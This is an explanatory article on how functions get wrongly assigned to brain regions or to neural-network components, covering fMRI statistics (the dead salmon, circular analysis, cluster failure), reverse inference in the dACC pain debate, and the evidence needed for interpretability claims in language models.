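# Spurious localisation in neuroscience and interpretability: when a function is wrongly assigned to a brain region, a neuron or a direction

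## What it means to locate a function, and what such a claim must show

A localisation claim assigns a function or trait to a particular part of a system. Neuroscientists make such claims about regions of the brain, for example that the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the brain's underside, is for recognising faces. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of artificial neural networks, make them about components of a network or patterns in its activity, for example that one pattern inside a language model is for refusing harmful requests. Both claims have the form "this part is for X", and researchers support both with similar evidence that activity in the part goes along with X or that interfering with the part changes X.

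A localisation is spurious when the evidence for it would look much the same if the part did not have that role. The face claim would be spurious if the patch responded to any object that people have long practice in telling apart, and faces were the only such objects in the experiment. The refusal claim would be spurious if the pattern tracked violent words and every harmful request in the test set contained some. A spurious localisation can be based on accurate measurements, and can even be true by luck, because the fault is in the inference from the measurements to the part's role.

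### Six claims of different strength

"This part is for X" can mean at least six things:

1. **Readable:** an observer who records the part's activity can tell from it whether X is going on.
2. **Used:** the system draws on that information, at that place, when it does X.
3. **Necessary:** without the part, X fails.
4. **Sufficient:** putting the part into the state that goes with X brings X about.
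5. **Specific:** the part serves X and not many other functions.
6. **Unique:** no other part serves X equally well.

The word "specificity" often covers both of the ideas that the list separates as specific and unique.

Suppose a householder claims that a certain fuse is for the doorbell. A meter on the fuse's wire shows when the bell rings, the bell draws its current through the fuse, and the bell goes dead when someone pulls the fuse out. The fuse is therefore readable, used and necessary. But the claim fails on sufficiency, because fitting a new fuse doesn't ring the bell; on specificity, because the same fuse feeds the hall light and the freezer; and on uniqueness, because the bell depends just as much on its button and its transformer. A dog that barks at every ring is only readable. A listener can tell from the barking that the bell has rung, but the bell would ring just as well without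 the dog.

### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method of functional brain imaging, measures the activity of nerve cells indirectly, through its effect on blood flow. Active tissue receives extra oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change because oxygen alters the magnetic properties of blood. The scanner takes a measurement every second or so for each voxel, a small cube of tissue typically two or three millimetres on a side. Each measurement is a single number that reflects the combined blood supply of some hundreds of thousands of neurons.

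To locate a function, researchers compare conditions. For example, they show people faces and other objects, and look for the voxels that respond more to faces (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). They can also train a classifier to identify what a person was looking at from the pattern across many voxels. Both methods yield correlations, and two errors are easy to make with them. Circular analysis is choosing voxels and measuring their effect with the same data, and reverse inference is concluding that a mental process occurred because a region associated with it was active.

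Even a sound correlation may show only that the information can be decoded. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which a picture's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

To test whether a brain region is necessary for a function, neuroscientists study patients with lesions, briefly disturb the region with magnetic pulses through the skull, or silence its cells in animals. A single lesion that impairs one ability is weak evidence that the region has a special role in it, since that ability may simply be more fragile than others. A stronger design, described by He and colleagues, is the double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs X and spares Y, while damage to region B impairs Y and spares X. The timing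 of the damage matters too. Hu and colleagues recount that silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, yet the birds soon recover after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song exaggerates the region's own role.

### What researchers measure in a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. In a mid-sized model, each list has a few thousand entries. A neuron is one unit of the network, with one activation value at each position. An attention head is a component within a layer that carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

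The list of activations at one layer and one position is a vector h. A direction v is a weighted combination of units, treated as one axis. The amount of v in h is the weighted sum v·h, a single number that may rise and fall with a concept or trait. A neuron is the special case in which only one unit has a nonzero weight.

Researchers find directions in several ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples. Given activations h from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, for example, training finds weights w for which w·h is high for one group and low for the other. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to rebuild h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, under a penalty for using too many at once. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and researchers name it afterwards from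 the texts on which it is active. The names deserve some caution, because different dictionaries can rebuild the activations about equally well.

Interventions change h while the model runs. Ablation silences a part by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. To ablate a direction v of length one, researchers subtract (v·h)v from h. Patching replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different input. Steering adds a direction to h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Such experiments are far easier in a model than in a brain. Researchers can record every unit exactly, run the same input a thousand times, and swap one internal state for another with a few lines of code. He and colleagues describe such swaps as often technically infeasible in neuroscience.

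### Which evidence supports which claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate what probing and steering can each show. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because earlier layers may hold another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Steering that raises the refusal rate supports a stronger claim, that changing the activations there changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. It leaves open whether the model normally uses that direction, whether the direction mixes several concepts, and whether the effect would hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals.

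Published claims are often worded too strongly. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than their methods supported. They graded the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which may just be conventional in the field, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

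Necessity and sufficiency must be defined before they can be tested. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), on how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, offers workable definitions. A component is necessary if replacing its activations with their average reduces the model's preference for the right verb form to near zero. It is sufficient if swapping its activations between two minimally different sentences shifts the verb predictions for one sentence towards those for the other. This shows only that the component is sufficient while the rest of the network is running. Joshi and colleagues define necessity more strictly, holding that a part was necessary for a given answer if the answer would have been different without it. They argue that an average effect over many prompts does not establish this, and that one must also specify what else stays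 fixed.

Some of these claims can be true of a component while others are false. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads in three language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on tasks that included arithmetic with clock times. Ablating five selected heads in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer on this task by 1.875, making that answer about six and a half times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Simple classifiers could also identify the kind of task from the selected heads in Qwen, with 77% to 91% accuracy. Many papers would assign the head a role on this evidence.

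Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. If the head carried the instruction to add, the answer should have shifted towards the sum. The copied activation raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.209, but a control activation, from a prompt with no change of operation, raised it by 1.338. The head therefore carried something broad about the prompt, not addition. Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and does not rule out that some untested component holds a portable "add" state.

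It is even easier to find a component that is necessary for a function but not specific to it. Quirke cites work in which a single weight among billions proved critical for text generation. Removing such a weight would presumably harm arithmetic, refusal and small talk alike, so the harm to arithmetic would not justify calling it the arithmetic weight.

### From Gall to Lashley, and back again in networks

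Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists thought the cortex was an undifferentiated organ involved in everything, according to *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*. The physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) held that each part had its own function. According to *From the Idea to Its Realization*, a history of neurosurgery, he divided the cortex into 27 areas responsible for traits such as parental love and benevolence as well as intelligence and memory, and his pupil Spurzheim raised the number to 37. Gall's followers, the phrenologists, inferred the size of each area from bumps on the skull. Pierre Flourens opposed him with experiments on rabbits and pigeons, whose results were consistent with the cortex working as a whole. Scientists kept Gall's general idea that parts of the cortex specialise, but they had long since abandoned skull-reading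 when Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) tested it rigorously with modern scans in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*. Discover reported the result as a refutation in *Debunking Phrenology with 21st Century Methods*.

It revived in 1861, when the Paris surgeon Paul Broca described a patient named Leborgne, who could say little except "tan" although his intelligence seemed sound. The autopsy revealed a lesion in the third frontal convolution of the left hemisphere, and Broca inferred that this was the seat of "the faculty of articulated language", as *Jackson's Parrot* quotes him. He reported ten more cases in 1863. *Language and language disorders* relates that by the following decade the neurologist David Ferrier could write of thousands of confirmations, and Carl Wernicke had shown that damage outside Broca's area disturbs language too. Leborgne's case was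 weak evidence for any precise location. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* notes Pierre Marie's later complaint that the damage to his left hemisphere was extensive and the examination inadequate. *Modern Brain Mapping* quotes the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson on the logical difficulty: "localization of a symptom is not localization of a function". Damage to a region can stop speech even if the region does not produce speech, just as damage to the fuse can stop the bell.

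Karl Lashley made the best-known experimental case against localisation. He trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of their cortex before or after the training, and found that performance depended on how much tissue he removed, not where he removed it from. He argued that intact cortex could take over the memory functions of the lost part (equipotentiality) and that the loss grew with the amount of damage (mass action). Others drew different conclusions from the same results, and Lashley himself accepted that elementary functions are localised. Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, reports the common view that opinion swings back and forth between supporters and opponents of localisation, but warns against exaggerating the division. Interpretability research has since followed a similar course. Hu and colleagues trace it from early findings of single units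 that respond to recognisable objects, through evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance, to the present interest in features, directions and circuits of many components.

### Localisations with good support

Some localisations are supported by several kinds of evidence. The fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other objects, and some patients with damage in that part of the brain can no longer recognise faces but still recognise everyday objects. Hu and colleagues cite lesion, inactivation and stimulation studies which show that face-selective neurons contribute to face perception, but add that what these neurons compute is a separate question. He and colleagues cite evidence from brain damage that language is separable from navigation, reasoning, mathematics and the understanding of other minds. Hu and colleagues also mention interpretable units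 in artificial vision networks whose manipulation changed the network's behaviour, and Quirke's screening found a set of five heads with a cleanly selective effect in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task.

Present-day critics of localisation accept much of the case for it. In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) argue that most brain areas take part in several kinds of mental activity and that several different systems can support the same function. Yet they credit the localising approach with essential insights into motor control and language, and they doubt that any serious neuroscientist believes all parts of the brain are interchangeable. They expect to find the most specialised circuitry in lower-level and automatic processes, such as the orderly map of the visual field in visual cortex.

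## The dead salmon: brain activity found by chance and by circular selection

A localisation claim can be wrong because the activity measured in a region may be noise. The best-known demonstration is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009). They put a dead salmon into an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person must have been feeling.

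The researchers then analysed the scan much as they would have analysed a person's. Photographs alternated with 12-second rests, and for each voxel they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during the rests. They kept a voxel if it lay in a group of at least three whose differences each had p < 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed. Several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity, and the later journal version by Bennett and colleagues also reports a smaller cluster in the spinal column. No voxels remained when they corrected for the number of tests, even if they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

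*The Failure of Blobology*, a later polemic about brain imaging, attributes the salmon result to susceptibility artifacts rather than chance. These artifacts are distortions of the signal where materials with different magnetic properties meet. The poster does show that the noise had some structure, since the most variable voxels lay in groups near the brightest parts of the image. Under either explanation, the signal did not reflect brain activity, but the cause affects the choice of remedy because correcting for chance does not reliably protect against artifacts.

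### How many false hits to expect

If researchers test m voxels that contain only noise, each at threshold α, they should expect mα false hits. With 100,000 voxels and α = 0.001, they should expect 100, which is also the figure *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* gives for a typical experiment. If the voxels are independent, the chance of no false hits is 0.999^100,000, which is effectively zero.

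The same calculation gives about 8 false hits for the salmon, and the researchers found 16. The excess isn't very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise and researchers usually smooth the image, averaging each voxel with its neighbours. False hits therefore come in clumps, and their number varies widely from scan to scan. Clumping also undermines a popular rule of thumb, which was to trust any group of more than about eight voxels at p < 0.001. Bennett and colleagues point out that researchers applied the same cut-offs whether they had searched 15,000 voxels or 45,000, though the cut-offs can't have been right for both.

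Proper corrections adjust the threshold to the size of the search. One kind controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false hit anywhere in the map. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 100,000 tests at an overall rate of 5% require p < 0.0000005 in each voxel. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels have correlated signals. Random field theory sets a less strict threshold from an estimate of how smooth the image is. Permutation methods shuffle the labels of the conditions or people many times, record the highest value in each shuffled map, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it.

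The other kind controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. In the usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, researchers rank the p values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k whose p value is no more than kq/m, and accept the first k voxels. Here q is the permitted share of false hits and m is the number of voxels tested. With q = 0.05 and 1,000 accepted voxels, about 50 at most should be false on average. If the salmon's 16 voxels had the smallest p values in the map, keeping all 16 would have required the weakest to have p ≤ 16 × 0.05/8,064, or about 0.0001, which is ten times stricter than the threshold they had passed.

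Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, describe the false discovery rate as the more lenient measure. That leniency disappears in a dead fish, because if a map has any hits, 100% of them are false.

Every major software package offered such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues checked the 2008 volumes of five journals and found corrections in 347 of 490 studies, about 71%. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 studies used them. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. These counts don't measure the share of false findings, since an uncorrected result can be true. Bennett and colleagues suspected that investigators were reluctant to lose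 statistical power, the ability to detect real effects. A stricter threshold does discard weak true effects along with noise.

### Why a selected voxel always looks strong

Correction limits how many noise voxels get into the map. It doesn't make the numbers that researchers then read off the map trustworthy.

Suppose that 20 people fill in an anxiety questionnaire and then hear angry speech in a scanner. For each of 100,000 voxels, researchers compute the correlation r between people's anxiety scores and their brain responses. The test statistic is

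t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

and with n = 20 it must exceed 3.92 in size to reach p < 0.001 (two-sided). Solving for r gives 0.68. If the data are pure noise and the voxels independent, about 100 will pass, roughly half with positive correlations and half with negative ones. None of them can have a correlation weaker than 0.68, and the average strength will be a little over 0.7.

The researchers might now report that activity in the positive voxels correlates with anxiety at about 0.7, and show a scatter plot with the points close to a line. The threshold guaranteed a correlation about that high, because even a voxel whose true correlation was 0.2 had to reach at least 0.68 in this sample to be reported. The reported strength depends heavily on the number of people, since the same threshold requires a correlation of 0.87 with 10 people but only 0.32 with 100. Small association studies of brain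 and behaviour inflate effects for the same reason.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, illustrated circular selection with the stock market. They correlated the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 New York securities over ten trading days. They then averaged only the correlations that passed a high threshold and got −0.87.

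### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

The paper had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and it began from correlations that seemed too high. One study, for example, had linked proneness to anxiety with the response of the right cuneus, a region at the back of the brain, at r = 0.96. Measurement error should make such values rare. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

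r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B),

where reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Vul and colleagues took 0.8 as a generous figure for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect true correlation should then yield only about 0.74 on average.

To find out where the higher values came from, they collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and individual traits, and asked the researchers how they had computed them. They obtained details for 53 articles. In 28 of these (53%), the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, then reported that correlation from the same data.

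Selection can also create a false contrast between regions. A 2006 study by Takahashi and colleagues reported that activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). A region of the temporal lobe showed the reverse, with correlations of 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. Vul and colleagues found that the researchers had picked the insula voxel for its correlation in men and the temporal voxel for its correlation in women. This inflated the correlation only for the sex used to pick each voxel, so noise could have produced the whole pattern, even though it looks like a correlational version of the double dissociation that lesion researchers value.

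In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied that the criticised studies had made a single, valid inference by testing every voxel in the brain and identifying those with a reliable correlation. They argued that the reported r merely restated the result of that test and that nobody had offered it as an estimate of the correlation's strength. Vul and colleagues (2009), in their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, answered with quotations. In one, from a 2005 paper, Lieberman and his co-authors compared such a correlation with one from a questionnaire and concluded that the brain measure explained 74% of the variation in a trait, while the questionnaire explained 16%.

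Nichols and Poline made a better defence, arguing that the examples built on pure noise don't apply to a study with a properly corrected threshold, because most or all of the voxels in its map will then have real correlations. They also noted that correlations vary a great deal in small samples. With 25 people the margin of error is about 0.4 either way, so an observed 0.9 is compatible with a true 0.7. In their reply, Vul and colleagues conceded that they had been wrong to call any single value impossible. They maintained that the pattern was still revealing, because 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses.

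By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that the reported correlations were inflated but disagreed about how much. Lieberman and colleagues estimated the inflation by comparing the circular and independent correlations in the survey, and judged it modest. Vul and colleagues objected that the inflation varies from study to study, so only reanalysis can reveal it. They knew of one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. The share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%, a large loss that still left a substantial effect.

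The defence therefore supports the claim that some correlation exists at a given place, provided that the correction was sound, but not that the place has much to do with the trait. Vul and colleagues observe that a true correlation of 0.1 with anxiety would explain 1% of the variation and could arise because anxious people breathe faster or drink more coffee, both of which alter the blood-oxygen signal. A strong correlation would be much harder to explain this way, so the inflated number made the localisation look better supported than it was.

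### Selecting with one set of data and measuring with another

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues show that double dipping, or using the same data for selection and analysis, distorts results whenever the selection criterion is not independent of the result under the null hypothesis. They ran widely used analyses on noise and obtained spurious effects both in comparisons of average activity and in classifiers trained on patterns of voxels.

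A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how subtle the error can be. The simulated region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. Researchers who select voxels by the difference between A and D will favour those in which noise happened to raise the response to A. If they then compare A with B in the same data, the response to A appears significantly stronger (p < 0.01). Selecting the voxels with independent data removes this spurious difference.

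The remedy is to select voxels with one set of data and measure their correlations with another. In the anxiety example, the researchers would keep the list of voxels from the first 20 people and measure the correlations again in 20 new people. If the first result was noise, the new correlations would scatter around zero, with 95% of them between about −0.44 and 0.44. If the true correlation is 0.3, they would scatter around roughly 0.3. The noise that got a voxel selected does not recur in the new data, so the selection does not bias the second estimate.

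Researchers can split the data by scanning run or by person. Vul and colleagues first recommended splitting by run, which means selecting voxels with half of each person's runs and measuring the correlation with the other half. This preserves statistical power because everyone is in both analyses, but chance features of the sample are also in both. If the few anxious volunteers happen to have a responsive cuneus for some unrelated reason, they will have it in both halves. In their reply, Vul and colleagues accepted that a valid general estimate might require a split between people. Researchers can also avoid the problem without splitting the data, by choosing a region from anatomy alone before they look at the trait.

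Circular analysis was common well beyond research on personality. According to *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, Kriegeskorte's team found at least one instance in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers (42%) that five leading journals had published in the previous year. Circular analysis also affects recordings from single cells. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons, then divide the neurons by baseline activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet at baseline only by chance, so their activity would have risen anyway.

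The error was not new in 2009. Vul and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Edward Cureton, who in 1950 chose test items for their ability to predict random outcomes. The resulting test appeared highly valid when he assessed it on the same data, but he dismissed such figures as "baloney".

### When the correction itself fails

Nichols and Poline's defence depends on sound corrections, and one widely used kind turned out to be unreliable. Researchers often test clusters of voxels instead of single voxels. They apply a cluster-forming threshold, say p < 0.01, and then check whether any group of adjoining voxels above it is larger than noise would produce. The rationale, as *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, is that noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a threshold than one. How much less likely depends on how far noise spreads through the image, which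 the software has to assume.

Vul and colleagues had already found researchers misusing the method. Many papers in their sample required ten adjoining voxels at p < 0.005, apparently relying on simulations that applied to a single flat slice of the brain. Pure noise in a three-dimensional image with one such study's settings would pass this test in nearly 100% of runs, and the researchers would have needed clusters of 41 voxels instead of ten.

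Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and a permutation method on scans of 499 healthy people resting with no task. They ran 3 million group analyses, treating the scans as if the people had been performing a task with invented timings, so any effect of the "task" was false. Unlike the dead salmon, these people had heartbeats, breathing and spontaneous thoughts, so the noise in their scans resembled that of an ordinary study.

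With the family-wise error rate set at 5%, about 5% of the analyses should have produced at least one false finding. The three packages stayed below that rate when testing single voxels, but their rate reached 70% in the worst cases when testing clusters. That figure is the proportion of null analyses with at least one false cluster, not the proportion of published findings that are false. The main cause was that similarity between voxels falls off with distance more slowly than in the packages' noise models, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the models predict. The permutation method, which takes the spread of noise from the data, generally stayed close to 5%.

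The paper also contained the sentence "These results question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies." *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected the headlines that followed, including Wired's claim that the bug called 15 years of research into question. Discover later reported Nichols's explanation that 40,000 was roughly the number of all fMRI studies, not of invalid ones. The researchers' correction, *Errata for Cluster failure*, replaced the figure with "a number of fMRI studies" and directed the warning mainly at weakly significant results.

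Critics disputed the novelty and scope of the finding more than the finding itself. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster tests fail only when researchers use a low cluster-forming threshold, and that this was well known and follows from the theory. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added that the error rates depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans, which Eklund's team had left at one default setting. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) responded in *Cluster failure revisited* with further task designs and an examination of physiological noise. The point about low thresholds narrows the problem considerably, since it excludes studies that tested single voxels or used a strict cluster-forming threshold. But specialists' knowledge of the weakness is little reassurance, because Vul and colleagues had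 found so many published papers that relied on a threshold of p < 0.005.

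## Pain and the anterior cingulate: choosing and naming a region after seeing the results

Even if a cluster of voxels survives every correction for chance and new data confirm the strength of its response, researchers still have to work out what the activity means. They often give the location an anatomical name, look up which mental processes earlier studies have linked with that name, and conclude that one of those processes occurred. Russell Poldrack popularised the term "reverse inference" for this last step in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006).

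The step is especially risky for the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a strip of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere, just above the fibres that join the two hemispheres. The dACC is active in many experiments, and researchers have connected it with pain, emotion, working memory, the detection of conflict between competing responses, and salience (a stimulus's power to attract attention). Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that pain best explains its activity. Their evidence came from Neurosynth, an automated database of more than 10,000 published fMRI studies.

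Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected the claim in two long blog posts that December, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* and *Still not selective*. In 2016 Wager, Atlas, Poldrack, Yarkoni and six others wrote a critical letter to the journal, *Pain in the ACC?*

### Reasoning from activity back to a mental process

An imaging study usually measures how likely activity is when people are in pain, P(activity | pain). Reverse inference needs the opposite quantity, the probability of pain when the region is active. Bayes' rule connects them:

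P(pain | activity) = P(activity | pain) × P(pain) / P(activity)

Here P(activity) is the overall probability of activity, with or without pain. P(pain) is the prior, the probability of pain before anyone looks at the scan.

In an invented example, a region is active in 40% of pain studies and 20% of all others, and 5% of studies involve pain. Out of 1,000 studies, 50 involve pain, and 20 of those show activity. Of the other 950, 190 show activity. So only 20 of the 210 studies that show activity involve pain, or about 10%. If half of the studies had involved pain, 200 of the 300 that showed activity would have been pain studies, or about 67%.

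In both cases, activity in the region doubles the odds of pain, because the region is active in 40% of pain studies and 20% of other studies. The scan contributes only this likelihood ratio, and the rest of the answer comes from the prior. If the region were active in 90% of both pain studies and other studies, the ratio would be one, and activity would be no evidence of pain even though pain reliably produced it.

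Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, using an earlier database of imaging results. Activity there raised the probability that a study concerned language from a prior of 50% to 69%. This is only modest evidence, even though Broca's area has perhaps the most famous function of any brain region.

### How Neurosynth turns articles into maps

Neurosynth's software extracts the words from each article and the coordinates of brain activity from its tables. It counts a voxel as active in a study if the voxel lies close to a reported coordinate. For any term, such as "pain", it can divide the database into studies that use the term often enough and studies that don't.

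A forward map for "pain" shows where pain studies consistently report activity. A reverse map shows where activity is more common in studies that use the word than in those that don't, so it gives less weight to regions that are active in nearly every kind of study. The website displays reverse maps as z-scores, which express how surprising the difference would be if the word and the activity were unrelated. The software can also use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a study uses the word, given that it reports activity at a voxel.

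Calculating that probability requires a prior. According to Yarkoni, "pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies and "memory" in about 16%. If these frequencies were used as priors, common words would usually get higher probabilities than rare ones, whatever the scan showed. Neurosynth's developers instead set the prior for every term to 50%. This makes terms easier to compare, but the resulting percentages apply to a hypothetical literature in which half of all studies use the word in question.

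Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge that Neurosynth also does not analyse how an article uses a term, and that it treats increases and decreases of activity in an article's tables alike. They add that researchers are more likely to report activity in a region where they expect it, so the database is biased towards those regions.

### The evidence for pain

Lieberman and Eisenberger began with 21 terms in four groups: pain, executive control, conflict and salience. In the forward maps, every term was associated with at least some activity in the dACC, which matched the region's reputation for responding to everything. In the reverse maps, only those for "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered much of the region.

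They then compared one term from each group at eight evenly spaced points along the middle of the dACC. "Pain" passed the threshold of z > 3.1 at seven points and "conflict" at one, while "executive" and "salience" passed at none. They deliberately chose a lenient threshold so that the other terms could pass more easily. Only "pain" passed under Neurosynth's stricter correction, which controls the false discovery rate. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points and "chronic pain" at another.

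The largest z-score for pain in the dACC was 11.98, compared with 13.30 for "visual" in the visual cortex and 10.41 for "memory" in the hippocampus, two links that few neuroscientists dispute. Lieberman and Eisenberger also cited lesion studies in humans and animals which suggest that the dACC contributes to the distress of pain but not to the sense of where it is. This is good evidence that the region has some connection with pain, and the critics agreed that it does. Yarkoni pointed out that in 2011 he and his colleagues had reported preferential activity for pain in the same region.

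### A high z-score and a low probability

Most of the argument was about what the z-scores could prove. A z-score grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the association. The invented region described earlier is active in 40% of pain studies and 20% of others. If the database contained 10,000 other studies, z would be about 5 with 100 pain studies and nearly 10 with 400. The likelihood ratio is two in both cases, so activity would be no stronger evidence of pain in the larger database.

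Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that "executive" appeared in 531 of the studies they used and "pain" in only 410, so the number of studies cannot explain why pain scored higher than executive control. They also defended z-scores, arguing that small samples inflate probabilities more easily. Yarkoni agreed that estimates for rare terms are unstable, but argued that the remedy is to wait for more data. Z-scores may still rank a weak but well-studied association above a strong one with few studies.

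He showed how the ranking changes when terms are ranked by probability. At one point in the dACC, with the 50% prior, the top terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At another they were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned". These lists are hard to trust in detail because some of the terms are rare and the gaps are small, but their instability counts against choosing any single term as the best match for the region.

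With the actual frequency of "pain" as the prior, the probability of a pain study given activity was no higher than 10% in most dACC voxels. The probabilities for "working memory" and "reward" were mostly 8% to 12%, and the probability for "motor", which occurs in about 18% of studies, was well above all three. On these figures, a researcher who guesses "pain" from dACC activity in an unfamiliar study will usually be wrong.

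The letter also reports a similar figure that does not rely on word counts. Neurosynth contained 647 studies with activity within 8 millimetres of one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be selective for pain. Wager and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and classified their topics by hand. Of these studies, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition, and 20% were about social and emotional processes.

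Different priors account for most of the gap between the 12% and the 82%. A rise from 50% to 82% means that activity multiplies the odds of pain by about 4.6. Applied to a prior of 3.5%, the same factor gives about 14%, which is close to 12%. The two camps had therefore measured evidence of roughly the same strength.

Neither starting point is right for every experiment. Researchers who press a hot plate to someone's arm can expect pain without looking at a scan. The inference matters when the presence of pain is in doubt, and in those cases the prior is also in dispute. For example, in 2003 Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague scanned people while others excluded them from a game. They took dACC activity as a sign that social rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. A reader who thought this unlikely beforehand would need far more than a factor of 4.6 to be persuaded.

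But the low probabilities don't refute a special link with pain. "Motor" gets a higher probability largely because so many studies concern movement, so it would have been the better guess even before anyone looked at the scan. The hand count has the same limitation, because it partly reflects what scientists choose to study. Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) made this objection in *Reply to Wager et al*, arguing that the letter's analysis underestimated the contribution of the dACC to pain and calling for adjusted hit rates and "fair priors". They also calculated probabilities across the whole dACC, which again favoured pain over executive control, conflict and salience.

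### Choosing the rivals

The reply presented probabilities for the whole dACC, but it compared pain with the same three rivals. Lieberman and Eisenberger had chosen these because other researchers had proposed them as functions of the dACC, but researchers had also proposed fear, reward, value learning and the control of automatic bodily functions such as heartbeat. Yarkoni found significant reverse associations for several of these somewhere in the dACC. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also mapped some emotional terms in a supplement, where "fear", "distress" and "negative affect" each had a smaller cluster in the region than pain did. "Reward" had one towards the front.

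Yarkoni also compared pairs of terms directly, using only studies that contained one term but not the other. Pain activated the dACC significantly more often than emotion or touch did, but not significantly more often than salience, fear or the control of bodily functions. The comparisons used only a few hundred studies, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that these processes activate the dACC equally often. Still, the database had not separated pain from those three.

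Even if pain clearly scored higher than other terms, the result would be hard to interpret, because pain is easier to produce in a scanner than most emotions. Researchers can adjust a device until it hurts nearly everyone. To produce fear or disgust, they mostly show pictures, which few volunteers find very upsetting. If the dACC played the same role in pain and fear, the stronger stimulus would still activate it more often. Yarkoni noticed that pain scored higher than almost every other term over large parts of the brain, well outside any region thought to handle pain. A difference in the strength of the stimuli would produce this pattern.

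In a blog post quoted by Yarkoni, Lieberman and Eisenberger responded to the criticism that they had not compared pain with fear, anxiety and bodily arousal. They saw no need for the comparison because they grouped these states with pain, since all of them involve distress. But if the states are interchangeable, the same results would support the claim that the dACC is selective for fear.

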